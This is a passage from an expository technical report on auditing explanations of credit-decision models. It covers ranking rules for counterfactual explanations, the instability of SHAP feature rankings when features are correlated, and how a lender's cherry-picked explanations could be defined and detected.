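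This does not make sparsity the right rule for the regulator. Suppose the methods had found a sixth candidate that changed only the type of employment. With one changed feature and a distance of 1, it would rank first under both rules. Gender would then appear in neither explanation, even though the model would treat women exactly as before. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* warns that a counterfactual that leaves a protected attribute unchanged is no evidence that the attribute was irrelevant.

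If the closest counterfactual changes gender, the model's treatment of this applicant depends on gender. Otherwise, the same candidate without the gender change would also get the different decision, and it would be closer. This holds only if the search found the closest candidate, and many algorithms stop before finding it. An auditor can check whether the gender change was needed by changing gender back in $e_1$ and running the model again.

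### How the scale decides

Candidates $e_1$ and $e_3$ each switch one two-valued feature, at a cost of 1, so these switches cancel out. What remains is €3,000 of income on one side, and €1,000 of income plus one year of age on the other. With $r_{\text{inc}}$ and $r_{\text{age}}$ for the two scales, $e_3$ is closer when

$$\Bigl(\frac{1000}{r_{\text{inc}}}\Bigr)^2+\Bigl(\frac{1}{r_{\text{age}}}\Bigr)^2<\Bigl(\frac{3000}{r_{\text{inc}}}\Bigr)^2,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \frac{r_{\text{inc}}}{r_{\text{age}}}<\sqrt{8{,}000{,}000}\approx 2828.$$

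The ratio is the amount of income that the rule treats as equal to one year of age. In the table it is €2,000, so the rule ranks $e_3$ first.

Now suppose the lender takes its scales from its training data, in which incomes span €200,000. If ages span 72 years, from 18 to 90, the exchange rate is €2,778 and $e_3$ still ranks first, with a distance of 1.000109 against 1.000112. If ages span 62 years, from 18 to 80, the rate is €3,226 and $e_1$ ranks first, with 1.000112 against 1.000143. In this example, a single 90-year-old in the data is enough to keep gender out of the explanation, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

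The table takes its scales from the candidates themselves. This works for an illustration but would be a poor rule in practice, because the winner can then depend on which losing candidates are in the list. If we delete $e_2$ and $e_5$, the remaining ages span only two years and the exchange rate rises to €5,000. The distance of $e_3$ grows to 1.122, and $e_1$ wins with 1.044.

Hinns and colleagues point out that scaling by the range also favours changes in numerical features over changes in categories. With an income range of €200,000, an explanation that requires €150,000 more income has a distance of 0.75, while one that requires only a permanent job has a distance of 1. The extra income therefore counts as the smaller change, though few applicants would agree.

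*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* suggests a different distance as a sensible first choice. It adds up the absolute changes and divides each one by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of a person from the median:

$$d(x,e)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{|x_j-e_j|}{\mathrm{MAD}_j}.$$

One unusually old customer hardly affects a median, so this scale avoids the problem with the 90-year-old. Adding absolute changes also tends to give explanations that leave most features unchanged. But if more than half of the applicants have permanent jobs, the MAD of employment is zero and the formula divides by zero. The provider has to choose another scale for such categorical features, and if gender is one of them, this choice affects how often gender appears in explanations.

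The same work tested three distances on a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. For each student, the algorithm looked for the smallest changes, as measured by each distance, that would produce an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With unscaled squared distances, the algorithm returned a grade average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6, although such averages normally stop at about 4. It returned 2.9 and 34.1 after scaling by each feature's standard deviation, and 2.7 and 34.9 with the MAD.

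The network's dependence on race was easier to detect than the dependence on gender in the loan example. Once the algorithm could only use the two race values in the data, all three distances gave explanations that changed the race of both Black students to white. An auditor can ask for such a comparison across distances, because a finding that appears under every reasonable scale does not depend on the provider's choice of scale.

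### Ties

Three of the five loan candidates change three features, so sparsity alone cannot rank them. Ties like this are common because a count of changes can take only as many values as there are features, and most counterfactuals change few features. Hinns and colleagues break the tie by the candidates' numbers, which reflect only the order in which a computer listed them. This puts $e_2$ above $e_3$. Yet both candidates require a permanent job, and $e_2$ also requires €5,000 and five years, where $e_3$ requires €1,000 and one year. If the lender excluded changes of gender, $e_2$ would come first, and the applicant would get needlessly demanding advice.

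Hinns and colleagues argue that frequent ties cast doubt on whether a ranking rule is sound, though they do not treat a tie as a sign of cherry-picking, since any tie-break is arbitrary. If most candidates tie for first place, the stated criterion only narrows the field and the tie-break chooses the explanation. An auditor who asked only about the criterion would not learn how that final choice was made.

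Lim, Prade and Richard (2025), in *Ranking counterfactual explanations*, replace the arbitrary tie-break with a preference for the explanation that applies most generally. Their example is a small table of defendants, based on data about predicted reoffending, where the counterfactuals are other people in the table. A young white man has a medium risk score. Two women with low scores each differ from him in two features, one in sex and race and the other in sex and age, so counting changes leaves them tied. On 12 real data sets, preferring the most general explanation left a single best one in more than 80% of cases. A general explanation may be useful to someone studying the model, but it is less clear why an applicant should get the one that fits the most other people.

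Having few ties does not make a rule sound either. Proximity rarely produces an exact tie, but with an income range of €200,000 it separated $e_1$ from $e_3$ by only a few millionths. A difference that small means nothing to the applicant, yet it determined whether she was told about gender.

Another approach applies several criteria at once. *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024) collects candidates from several algorithms and removes those that are invalid or not actionable. It then drops every candidate that another dominates, meaning the other is at least as good on all criteria and better on at least one. It picks a compromise from the rest, the candidate nearest to an imaginary one with the best value on every criterion.

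With sparsity and distance as the criteria, the dominance step keeps only $e_1$ and $e_3$ from the loan table. This removes three poor candidates for good reasons but leaves open whether to mention gender. The compromise step again depends on scaling. The two remaining candidates tie exactly if we rescale both criteria over just those two, but $e_1$ wins if we rescale over all five. If the procedure first removes changes of gender as not actionable, only $e_2$ and $e_3$ remain, and $e_3$ wins easily. This filter therefore affects what a regulator would learn more than the ranking does.

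### What the axioms exclude

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, start with nine axioms, properties that one might want from a counterfactual explainer, and prove which of them can hold at the same time. They define an explainer as any function that takes a model and a person and returns a set of explanations, each a list of feature values.

| Axiom | Requirement |
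|---|---|
| Success | Every person gets at least one explanation. |
| Non-Triviality | No explanation is empty. |
| Equivalence | People with the same decision get the same explanations. |
| Feasibility | An explanation lists only values that the person already has. |
| Coreness | An explanation lists only values that everyone with this decision has. |
| Sceptical Validity | Anyone who differs from the person in exactly the listed values gets a different decision. |
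| Novelty | An explanation lists only values that the person does not have. |
| Strong Validity | Nobody with the listed values gets this person's decision. |
| Weak Validity | Putting the listed values into the person's record changes the decision. |

"Feasibility" has an unusual meaning here and has nothing to do with whether a person could make a change.

No explainer can satisfy all nine. Amgoud and Cooper prove that seven combinations are impossible, and the simplest is Success, Feasibility and Weak Validity. If an explanation lists only values the person already has, putting them into the record changes nothing, so the decision stays the same.

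Success, Novelty and Strong Validity are also incompatible. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have a permanent job and ask for a medium-sized loan, and refuses everyone else. One refused applicant has a temporary job and asked for a medium-sized loan. The natural explanation is "a permanent job", but this does not guarantee approval, since the lender refuses people with permanent jobs who ask for large loans. Only the full combination guarantees approval, and it includes the loan size, which the applicant does not need to change. An explainer that always gives an answer and mentions only changes therefore cannot always guarantee the new outcome.

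No explanation method can satisfy Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Novelty together, either. For example, a model with two yes/no features might refuse people who answer yes to both or no to both. Equivalence requires two refused people with opposite answers to get the same explanation. Novelty allows that explanation to contain only values that neither person has, but between them they have every possible value. An auditor therefore should not treat different counterfactuals for two refused applicants as a fault in itself.

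The remaining combinations lead to five types of counterfactual. Amgoud and Cooper illustrate them with a model that decides where to take a friend, based on the temperature and the friend's favourite activity.

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

Two of the types are necessary reasons, which are facts about a case whose absence would change the decision. A global necessary reason holds in every case with the same decision. "Hot" is one for the beach, because the model chooses the beach only when it is hot. The cinema has none, because the cases where the model chooses it have no temperature or activity in common. A sceptical necessary reason concerns a single case. "Mild" is one for a climber on a mild day, because the model would not choose the mountain for the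 climber at any other temperature. It is not global, because the model chooses the mountain for skiers when it is freezing.

The other three are sufficient reasons, which name something that is not the case and would change the decision if it were. A global sufficient reason rules out a decision for everyone. For example, "reading" rules out the mountain in any weather. A sceptical sufficient reason gives the same guarantee but lists only values that are new to the person. For the climber on a mild day, "reading" is a sceptical sufficient reason, but "hot and climbing" is not, because the person already climbs. A credulous sufficient reason only has to change the decision when everything else stays the same. For a reader on a freezing day, "skiing" changes the decision from the cinema to the mountain. But skiing does not rule out the cinema in general, because the model's decision for skiers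 on mild days is the cinema.

According to Amgoud and Cooper, nearly all existing counterfactual explainers return credulous sufficient reasons, which always exist. They think necessary reasons would suit people better because one short statement covers every alternative value, but necessary reasons often do not exist.

The central theorem for ranking rules concerns Success, Novelty and Weak Validity. Call a list of values $E$ acceptable for a person $x$ if it contains only new values and putting it into $x$'s record changes the decision. A faithful ranking places every acceptable list strictly above every unacceptable one, and may order the acceptable lists in any way. An explainer $L$ satisfies the three axioms exactly when there is a faithful ranking $\succeq_x$ such that

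$$L(x)=\max(\mathbb{E},\succeq_x),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the set of all possible lists and $\max$ picks out those that no other list beats.

For one direction of the proof, a model that makes at least two different decisions always has some acceptable list, so the top of a faithful ranking contains only acceptable lists. For the other direction, we can take any explainer that satisfies the axioms and rank its answers first, the other acceptable lists next and the unacceptable ones last. This ranking is faithful regardless of how the explainer chose its answers.

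Amgoud and Cooper then prove that choosing the fewest changes gives a faithful ranking, as does choosing the smallest distance under any distance measure. The sparsity rule that picks $e_1$ and the proximity rule that picks $e_3$ therefore both qualify. The axioms exclude rules that return nothing, return changes that do not work, or include values the applicant already has. They do not determine which of the remaining rules to use, and they allow some strange ones, such as a rule that always reports the largest valid change.

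The theorem is more useful for checking filters. Amgoud and Cooper note that requiring changes to be actionable can violate Success. If only a change of gender would alter a decision and the procedure removes all such changes, the applicant gets no explanation. A lender could instead rank actionable changes first and keep the others as a last resort, which is still a faithful ranking. An auditor should ask what the procedure does when the filter removes every change.

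Checking that an explanation is acceptable is also much easier than checking that it is the best. The first check takes one run of the model. But for models written as logical formulas, confirming that no smaller or closer change exists is co-NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Often an auditor can only confirm that an explanation ranks first among the candidates that the specified algorithms found.

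### What the rules assume about people

A credulous sufficient reason can describe the model correctly and still be a poor guide to what a person should do, because it works only if everything else stays the same, and often it doesn't. Barocas and colleagues describe a lender whose model uses income and length of employment. An applicant who is told she needs a higher income may take a better-paid job, which resets her length of employment, so the lender may refuse her again. If she waits for a raise in her present job instead, both features go up, and a smaller raise than the explanation specified may be enough.

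The usefulness of a counterfactual also depends on how long the change would take. Suppose an applicant could get credit with either $5,000 more income or six more months of employment. If earning the raise would take six months of especially hard work, she could just wait. But if she needs credit now and can change jobs at once, income may be the better feature to mention. The distances between her record and the two alternatives are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only distance can't account for the difference.

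Barocas and colleagues also object to scales that come only from the training data. One lender's data might make a year of work equivalent to $5,000 of income, and a competitor's might make it equivalent to $10,000. An applicant might qualify at both lenders with either $8,000 more income or one more year of work. The first lender would tell her to work another year and the second would tell her to earn more, only because their data differ.

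The most sensible scale for ranking counterfactual explanations is arguably how much money, effort or time a change would really take. But this varies between people and depends on matters the model does not cover. For example, someone who plans to change jobs for better health insurance will not stay in the old one to improve a credit application. Research with users supports the point that people differ. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found in a pilot study that common measures matched people's preferences poorly. The paper then developed a measure that weights each change by how hard the individual finds it. This measure predicted which explanation people preferred about 84% of the time and matched preferences 34% better than measures such as proximity. However, *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*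 (2026) still describes the systematic evidence on how well metrics match users' judgments as limited.

A lender that wanted to use such weights would have to learn a lot about its applicants, perhaps including their health and family plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on people's privacy to give them useful choices. The lender could instead offer several explanations, or a tool that lets applicants try out changes, and leave the weighing to them. But someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model, so lenders who want to keep it secret are unlikely to offer much of either.

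The rules also depend on assumptions about the model. Applicants can seldom meet a target exactly, so advice to stay longer in a job is safe only if more years never lower an applicant's chances. A model might raise the score of people with two to four years in their job and lower it for those with five or more. Loans also come with different interest rates, and an explanation of how to get a high-interest loan may be useless to someone who would accept only a low rate. The lender decides which rate the explanation refers to.

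Finally, all these improvements assume that the applicant wants advice. If she wants to know why the lender refused her, she may need to hear about the features she cannot change. US credit law requires lenders to state the principal reasons for a refusal, and the official guidance suggests a different ranking rule, under which the lender can report the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of those who only just passed, or of all applicants. This rule identifies the applicant's greatest weaknesses, while a counterfactual rule identifies the easiest way to get approved. Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations built around easy changes may hide that a decision depended largely on race, and may lead people to believe that the outcome was under their control.

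## Can features be ranked by importance when they are correlated?

Providers use feature attributions to rank individual features from most to least important, whereas the ranking rules for counterfactuals order whole explanations. When two features carry much the same information, as salary and neighbourhood often do, their order can depend on how SHAP fills in missing features and on which of several equally good models the provider happened to train.

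### From scores to a ranking

Suppose half of a lender's applicants have a high salary. Nine in ten of them live in an affluent area, and nine in ten of the rest live in a poor one. The lender's model gives people with a high salary a 0.8 chance of approval and everyone else a 0.2 chance. The model receives the applicant's area as an input but ignores it.

For an applicant with a low salary from a poor area, SHAP has to fill in a salary when only the area is treated as known. If it draws salaries from all applicants, as if salary were unrelated to area, the average output is 0.50. If it draws only from applicants in poor areas, the average is $0.9\times 0.2+0.1\times 0.8=0.26$.

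| | Salary drawn from all applicants | Salary drawn from people in the same kind of area |
|---|---|---|
| Output with nothing known | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Output with only salary known | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Output with only area known | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Output with both known | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| SHAP score of salary | −0.30 | −0.18 |
| SHAP score of area | 0 | −0.12 |

As before, each score averages a feature's effect over the two orders. In the right-hand column, area lowers the output by 0.24 if it comes first and has no effect if it comes second.

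To rank features for the model as a whole, providers usually average the absolute scores over $N$ applicants:

$$I_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\phi_j(x_i)|.$$

Without the absolute values, positive and negative scores would cancel. In the left-hand column, half of the applicants get +0.30 for salary and half get −0.30, so the plain average would be zero. Averaging the absolute values gives salary an importance of 0.30 and area an importance of zero. The same calculation for the second method gives about 0.20 for salary and 0.12 for area. Salary ranks first under both methods, but only the second gives any weight to area.

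### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

The first method produces marginal Shapley values, also called interventional, and the second produces conditional ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes marginal values as measuring how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to take a reference value, and conditional values as measuring how the expected prediction changes when someone learns the feature's value. The two agree only when the features are independent.

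Area gets credit in the conditional version because it helps predict salary. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) gives the simplest case, a function that returns its first input and never uses the second. If the inputs are correlated, the second still gets a conditional score. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a medical model that uses a patient's body mass index but not their weight. Weight receives credit under the conditional method, while the marginal method shows which of the two the model depends on.

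The marginal method has a drawback too, because it tests the model on combinations that may never occur, such as a 20-year-old's age paired with someone else's 15 years of work. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates this with two correlated features. Many of the test points lie well outside the training data, so the model has to extrapolate. Aas, Jullum and Løland, cited in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argued that this can give highly correlated features implausibly large scores in risk management. Conditional values avoid most such combinations, but they are harder to calculate because they require an estimate of how the features depend on each other.

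Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither method is better in general. They tested both on credit risk and biological discovery, and a different method performed better in each. An auditor can see the difference by replacing the area in the example with the applicant's ethnic group. If the auditor asks whether the model uses ethnic group, the marginal score of zero is the right answer. If the auditor asks whether approvals differ by ethnic group, they clearly do, and only the conditional score reflects this. But the conditional score cannot show whether the model uses ethnic group or only something correlated with it.

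Hwang and colleagues also treat the background records as part of the definition of what SHAP estimates, so different sets of records define different target values. When they replaced the background records with a few cluster centres, SHAP's scores varied less from run to run but could differ sharply from scores based on the full training data. An explanation specification should therefore state both the background data and the method used to fill in left-out features, and an auditor should not treat agreement between reruns as evidence that the scores are accurate.

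### Faithful, stable and complete

Even with these choices fixed, the ranking depends on the model. Suppose area predicts repayment just as well as salary, and the lender retrains and gets a second model that uses area the way the first used salary. The two models are equally accurate and give the same output for nine in ten applicants. But in the second model, area ranks first and salary last, with both marginal and conditional values.

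Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can handle such pairs of models in every way one might want. They define three properties, where $I_j(f)$ is the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$:

- A ranking is faithful to $f$ if it places $j$ above $k$ whenever $I_j(f)>I_k(f)$.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
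- It is complete if it decides every pair of features, with no ties.

"Complete" here has nothing to do with the completeness of SHAP, which concerns the sum of its scores.

The proof assumes that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, there is a model $f$ in which $j$ is more important and a model $f'$ in which $k$ is more important. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features first, and a stable ranking has to keep the same order for both models. The ranking is therefore unfaithful to $f'$ if it puts $j$ first, and to $f$ if it puts $k$ first.

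This limit differs from the one that Bilodeau and colleagues proved, which concerns what an attribution reveals about a single model. The argument is short, and Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that it amounts to saying that one fixed ranking cannot match models that rank the features differently. Its practical importance depends on whether equally good models actually rank features in opposite orders.

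They show that this must happen when two features are interchangeable. If swapping salary and area leaves the statistics of the population unchanged, we can take any model that favours salary, swap its two inputs, and get an equally accurate model that favours area. Real features are rarely interchangeable, so it matters how different they must be before the order settles. In one simulation, two features with equal effects on the target changed places in about half of the retrained models, whether their correlation was 0.5 or 0.99. Correlation mattered once the effects differed. At a correlation of 0.5, effects of 1.1 and 0.9 were different enough to stop the reversals. At 0.99, the order still reversed close to half the time with effects of 1.5 and 0.5. These thresholds are rough, because two of the simulations disagree. At a correlation of 0.9, with effects of 1.1 and 0.9, the order reversed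 48% of the time in one and never in the other.

### What the computer-checked proof covers

Caraker and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof. The central theorem needs no axioms about machine learning, only the assumption that models with opposite orders exist. Their other results rely on axioms about how particular models behave. The version for boosted trees uses four of these axioms, and a formula for how lopsided the ranking becomes uses nine. All 16 are needed only for a bound on how much testing is needed and for the result that averaged rankings stabilize as the number of models grows.

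*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) examines in more detail the process described by the axioms for boosted trees. Gradient boosting builds a model from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree splits on salary, it removes part of the signal that salary shares with area. The remaining signal slightly favours salary, so later trees tend to split on it again, and importance builds up on whichever feature came first. In an experiment with five equally important features, this concentration grew as trees were added to a single model, but stayed flat when the same number of trees was spread over independently trained models.

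The axioms turn this into exact numbers. With $T$ trees and a correlation of $\rho$, the first feature gets $T/(2-\rho^2)$ splits and each correlated rival gets $(1-\rho^2)T/(2-\rho^2)$. If importance is proportional to the number of splits, then

$$\frac{I_{\text{first}}}{I_{\text{other}}}=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives a split ratio of 5.26, but in experiments with trees of four different depths, the ratio was between 1.30 and 2.49. Lean guarantees that the formula follows from the axioms, but the axioms describe real boosted trees poorly, so an auditor should not use the formula to estimate how distorted a ranking is. Lean also exposed two contradictions in an earlier version of the axioms.

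### How often rankings change

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public data sets to see how common the problem is. For each one, they trained 20 boosted-tree models with different random seeds and compared the SHAP rankings. They counted a data set as unstable if any two features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%, where the flip rate is the share of models that rank the two features in the opposite order from the majority. By this standard, 52 data sets (68%) were unstable.

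They call this a conservative lower bound, because 20 models are too few to detect many of the unstable pairs. A flip rate above 10% requires at least three reversals among the 20 models. A pair with a true flip rate of 10% has only a 32% chance of reaching that number, and a pair with a true rate of 15% has about a 60% chance.

But the test can also flag pairs that rarely reverse. A pair with a true reversal rate of 5% will show three or more reversals 7.5% of the time. A data set with 20 such pairs that varied independently would have a 79% chance of counting as unstable. This may partly explain why 40 of the 43 data sets with at least 20 features were unstable, compared with 12 of the 34 smaller ones. The survey also counted reversals anywhere in the ranking, so a data set could count as unstable because its 15th and 16th features changed places. The 68% is therefore not a reliable estimate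 of how often the leading feature would change.

Some reversals do affect leading features. In a well-known breast tumour data set, the largest perimeter and the largest area have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped 48% of the time. Of the 435 pairs of features, 162 flipped more than 10% of the time. This fell to 102 when every model was tested on the same patients, so some of the apparent instability came from changing the test patients.

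High correlation did not always make the ranking of credit features unstable. Caraker and colleagues warn in their introduction that income and debt-to-income ratio could each rank first about half the time. In their simulated credit data, where these two features had a correlation of 0.99, the order flipped only 8% of the time. Income and credit score had a correlation of 0.98 but never swapped ranks, because one clearly mattered more. No correlated pair flipped in real data on 32,581 Lending Club loans, where the highest correlation was 0.86.

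A second simulation examined the reasons individual applicants would receive, which matter where lenders must disclose them. It had 10,000 applications, five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and three unrelated features. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason depended on which of 25 models produced it. The most common swap was between salary and bonus, affecting 10.8%. An applicant told that her bonus was too low, rather than her salary, has perhaps learned much the same thing, so the practical harm depends on which features are swapped.

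More training data can help rank correlated features. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) compared SHAP explanations from well-performing models on five data sets in *Can we Agree?*. The explanations varied widely when the models had fewer than 128 training records and gradually converged as the number grew. We would expect this convergence for features that differ in importance, but more data would not settle the order of features that are fully interchangeable.

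### Averaging over models and reporting ties

A provider willing to give up completeness can train many models, average their importance scores and report a tie where the average does not settle the order. Caraker and colleagues call their version DASH, short for diversified aggregation of SHAP. On the breast-tumour data, agreement between repeated runs (1 is perfect) was 0.376 when each run explained its single best model, about 0.86 when it averaged models that differed only in their seeds, and 0.925 with DASH. The full procedure deliberately varies the models' settings, but most of the gain comes from training the models independently.

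How many models this takes depends on how close the two features are. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference between their average importances, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the difference from one model to the next. Averaging over $M$ models reduces that standard deviation to $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$. If the differences are roughly normal, the average puts the features in the wrong order with probability $\Phi(-\Delta\sqrt{M}/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. To keep this below 5%, $\Delta\sqrt{M}/\sigma$ must be at least 1.645, so

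$$M\ \ge\ 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

For tumour perimeter and area, $\Delta/\sigma$ is about 0.15, so the formula gives $2.71/0.15^2\approx 120$ models. With 25 models, it predicts the wrong order 23% of the time, and the observed rate was 30%. Caraker and colleagues report that the reversals disappeared when they averaged over 50 models. But they had trained only 50, so they could calculate only one 50-model average.

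If the features are exactly equal, $\Delta$ is zero, and averaging over any number of models only replaces one arbitrary order with another, so the provider has to declare a tie. Averaging can also fail to settle the order in practice. On the tumour data, the least stable pair still had a flip rate of 48% after averaging over 25 models.

To decide which pairs to tie, Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference by its standard error:

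$$Z=\frac{|\bar I_j-\bar I_k|}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{M}}.$$

They report a tie when $Z$ is below 1.96 and otherwise treat the order as stable. But the test only shows that the average difference is probably real. By their own formula, the flip rate, which is the share of single models with the opposite order, is about $\Phi(-Z/\sqrt{M})$. For a pair that just passes the test, this is 19% with five models and 35% with 25. An auditor who wants to know whether the next retrained model will keep the order should look at the flip rate, not $Z$. Ties can also be awkward to report, because salary may tie with bonus, and bonus with overtime, while salary still ranks above overtime.

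These tests require the provider's training data and software, which outside auditors often lack. A less demanding screen needs only one boosted-tree model and flags pairs of correlated features that the trees use about equally often. On the tumour data, it flagged 49 pairs, of which 46 were unstable. But it found only 27% of unstable pairs, so an auditor cannot assume a ranking is stable just because the screen flagged nothing.

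An auditor who can retrain the model also has to decide what to vary. One popular boosting program produces the same model every time when its random sampling is off, so 50 reruns gave 50 identical rankings. When Caraker and colleagues instead trained it on different 80% samples of the data, 45 pairs were unstable. The auditor should check SHAP's own randomness separately, by keeping the model fixed and changing only the background records. With neural networks on the tumour data, changing the background records made 11% of pairs unstable, compared with 87% for retraining. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally mattered more on small data sets, while SHAP's sampling mattered more on large ones.

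### What the average describes

In *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) recommend averaging the predictions of several models and explaining the combined model, instead of averaging the models' importance scores. They want to know how important a feature is in the world, for example which proteins help predict a disease. Averaging the scores reduces random variation but leaves each model's errors in place, while averaging the predictions reduces the errors themselves. For common measures of error, the combined model is never worse than its members are on average. In their tests, explaining the combined model gave more accurate estimates of importance, particularly for complex models.

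Averaging the signed SHAP scores of several models, with the same background data, gives exactly the scores of a model that averages their outputs, because SHAP scores are built from averages of the model's output. The paper on first-mover bias averages signed scores. *The Attribution Impossibility* takes absolute values before averaging, which can change the result. If a feature raises an applicant's output by 0.2 in one model and lowers it by 0.2 in another, it has no effect in the combined model, but its average absolute score is 0.2. A ranking by average absolute scores therefore may not match the ranking for any of the models, including the combined one.

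This matters for an auditor judging one deployed model. The lender has two equally accurate models, one that uses only salary and one that uses only area. Averaging their marginal importances gives both features the same score, 0.15. Suppose the lender uses the salary model and refuses an applicant with a low salary who lives in an affluent area. It would be false to tell her that salary and area were jointly responsible, because the salary model does not use area. The area model would have given her a 0.8 chance of approval.

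Caraker and colleagues nevertheless recommend the averaged ranking for notices to refused applicants and for audits of discrimination. They prove that if a stand-in for a protected attribute and a harmless feature are interchangeable, an audit of a single model will flag the stand-in with a probability of one half. They conclude that the result depends on the random seed and not on the model's reliance on the protected attribute. But the seed determines which model the lender gets, and the models rely on different features. An auditor who examines the salary model and one who examines the area model will reach opposite conclusions, and both will be right. If area stands in for ethnic group, the lender's choice of model affects who gets a loan, and an averaged ranking that ties the two features would hide this effect.

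Stability is the right requirement when a claim is about more than one model. If a lender retrains its model every month and tells its regulator that salary matters most in its lending, the regulator needs to know whether the claim will hold for next month's model. Stability also matters to a scientist who wants to learn about the population, and to a regulator who suspects that a provider chose deliberately among equally good models. Caraker and colleagues accept that a fixed model has a perfectly reproducible ranking and that someone debugging it needs that model's own scores, with a warning about the unstable pairs. An auditor of individual decisions also needs those scores and the warning. If the lender makes its decisions with the combined model, the conflict disappears, because the averaged signed scores describe the model in use.

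## When is a counterfactual explanation cherry-picked, and can its quality scores show it?

A lender may have a good rule for ranking explanations and still send an applicant one that the rule does not rank highly. Researchers had often raised this concern about counterfactuals, but Hinns and colleagues found no precise definition of the practice in the literature and wrote one. They then tested whether an outside auditor could detect it from the usual measures of explanation quality or by rerunning the provider's procedure.

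### A rank above one

The ranking rule, with its tie-break, gives every admissible explanation for an applicant $x$ its own place. If $\operatorname{rank}_x(e)$ is the place of explanation $e$, then $e$ is cherry-picked when

$$\operatorname{rank}_x(e)>1.$$

Of the five candidate explanations for the 30-year-old loan applicant, $e_1$ ranks first under the sparsity rule, so a lender that reports any of the other four is cherry-picking. Reporting $e_4$ or $e_5$ counts even though both mention gender, as $e_1$ does, because only an explanation's rank matters, not what it hides.

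The size of the loss does not matter either, even if it is only the few millionths that can separate $e_1$ from $e_3$ under the proximity rule. It is therefore useful for an auditor who finds a breach to also report how much worse the provider's explanation was, $u(x,e^*)-u(x,e)$, where $e^*$ is the top-ranked candidate. If the difference is zero, the provider violated only the tie-breaking rule.

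Hinns and colleagues assume that the specification is sound and that the provider set it without regard to the explanations it would produce. If the specification isn't sound, a helpful act can count as cherry-picking under their definition. For example, an arbitrary tie-break might put the needlessly demanding $e_2$ first, and an employee who sent the easier $e_3$ instead would then meet the definition.

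The provider also has to fix the set of admissible explanations. Suppose a lender runs a random search once and reports the result, but its specification allows any of ten seeds. If the ten results all differ in utility and no seed is better than another in advance, the lender has a nine in ten chance of counting as cherry-picking, even though it never chose among results. If the specification doesn't limit the seeds, almost any explanation will have a better alternative. Hinns and colleagues conclude that nobody can apply the definition in practice without explicit limits on the models and methods.

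The definition does not mention intent, so a clerk who copies the wrong line of a table produces a rank above one, as does a bank that hides discrimination. Goethals and colleagues, by contrast, consider only providers who knowingly choose an explanation that serves their own ends, not those who misjudge what the recipient needs. *Explanation Hacking* (2024) argues that explanations built around feasible changes can lead to "explanation hacking", which undermines their ethical status. The name recalls p-hacking, where scientists try one analysis after another until a result looks significant, often without thinking of it as cheating. A data scientist who reruns an algorithm until the explanation looks sensible may be doing much the same thing in good faith.

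Leaving out intent suits an auditor, who can check an explanation's rank but not why it was chosen. But most readers will take "cherry-picking" as an accusation, so an auditor who has found only that the explanation was not ranked first would do better to report that it did not follow the rule.

### Which rule counts

Hinns and colleagues are inconsistent about which rule determines the rank. They first define cherry-picking by the stated ranking, but later tie it to the provider's true utility function, which an auditor never sees. The difference matters in their experiments, where Bob states one rule but secretly follows another that avoids certain features. Everything he reports ranks first under his secret rule, so he never cherry-picks if that rule is his true utility function.

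No provider would cherry-pick on this reading, because for any possible choice there is some rule that favours it. For example, a rule could give the chosen explanation a utility of 1 and all others 0. The definition makes more sense if it refers to the rule that the provider committed to before seeing the candidates. A private wish to avoid certain features does not count as that rule just because the provider always acts on it.

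The rule in force and the rule that the auditor receives can differ, which gives four possible cases:

| | Ranks first under the stated rule | Does not rank first under the stated rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Ranks first under the rule in force** | No cherry-picking, and a rerun finds no mismatch. | No cherry-picking, but a rerun finds a mismatch, perhaps because the provider disclosed an outdated rule. |
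| **Does not rank first under the rule in force** | Cherry-picking that a rerun misses. | Cherry-picking that a rerun can find. |

### Omittance

Omittance produces the case in the lower left. Suppose the rule in force at the lender is sparsity, so it should report $e_1$. After seeing the candidates, the lender prefers $e_3$, which doesn't mention gender, and tells the auditor that its rule is proximity. A rerun under proximity ranks $e_3$ first, so the file looks correct.

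The lender could even give a good reason for choosing proximity, since sparsity produces so many ties.

A rule chosen afterwards cannot justify every explanation, though. No rule that prefers smaller changes could put $e_4$ first, because $e_4$ makes the same switch of gender as $e_1$, requires €7,000 more income and adds two years of age. An auditor can therefore reject some explanations without knowing the true rule, by finding a candidate that changes at least one feature less and none more. The auditor cannot use $e_1$ to reject $e_3$ this way, because $e_3$ requires less income than $e_1$ and does not change gender.

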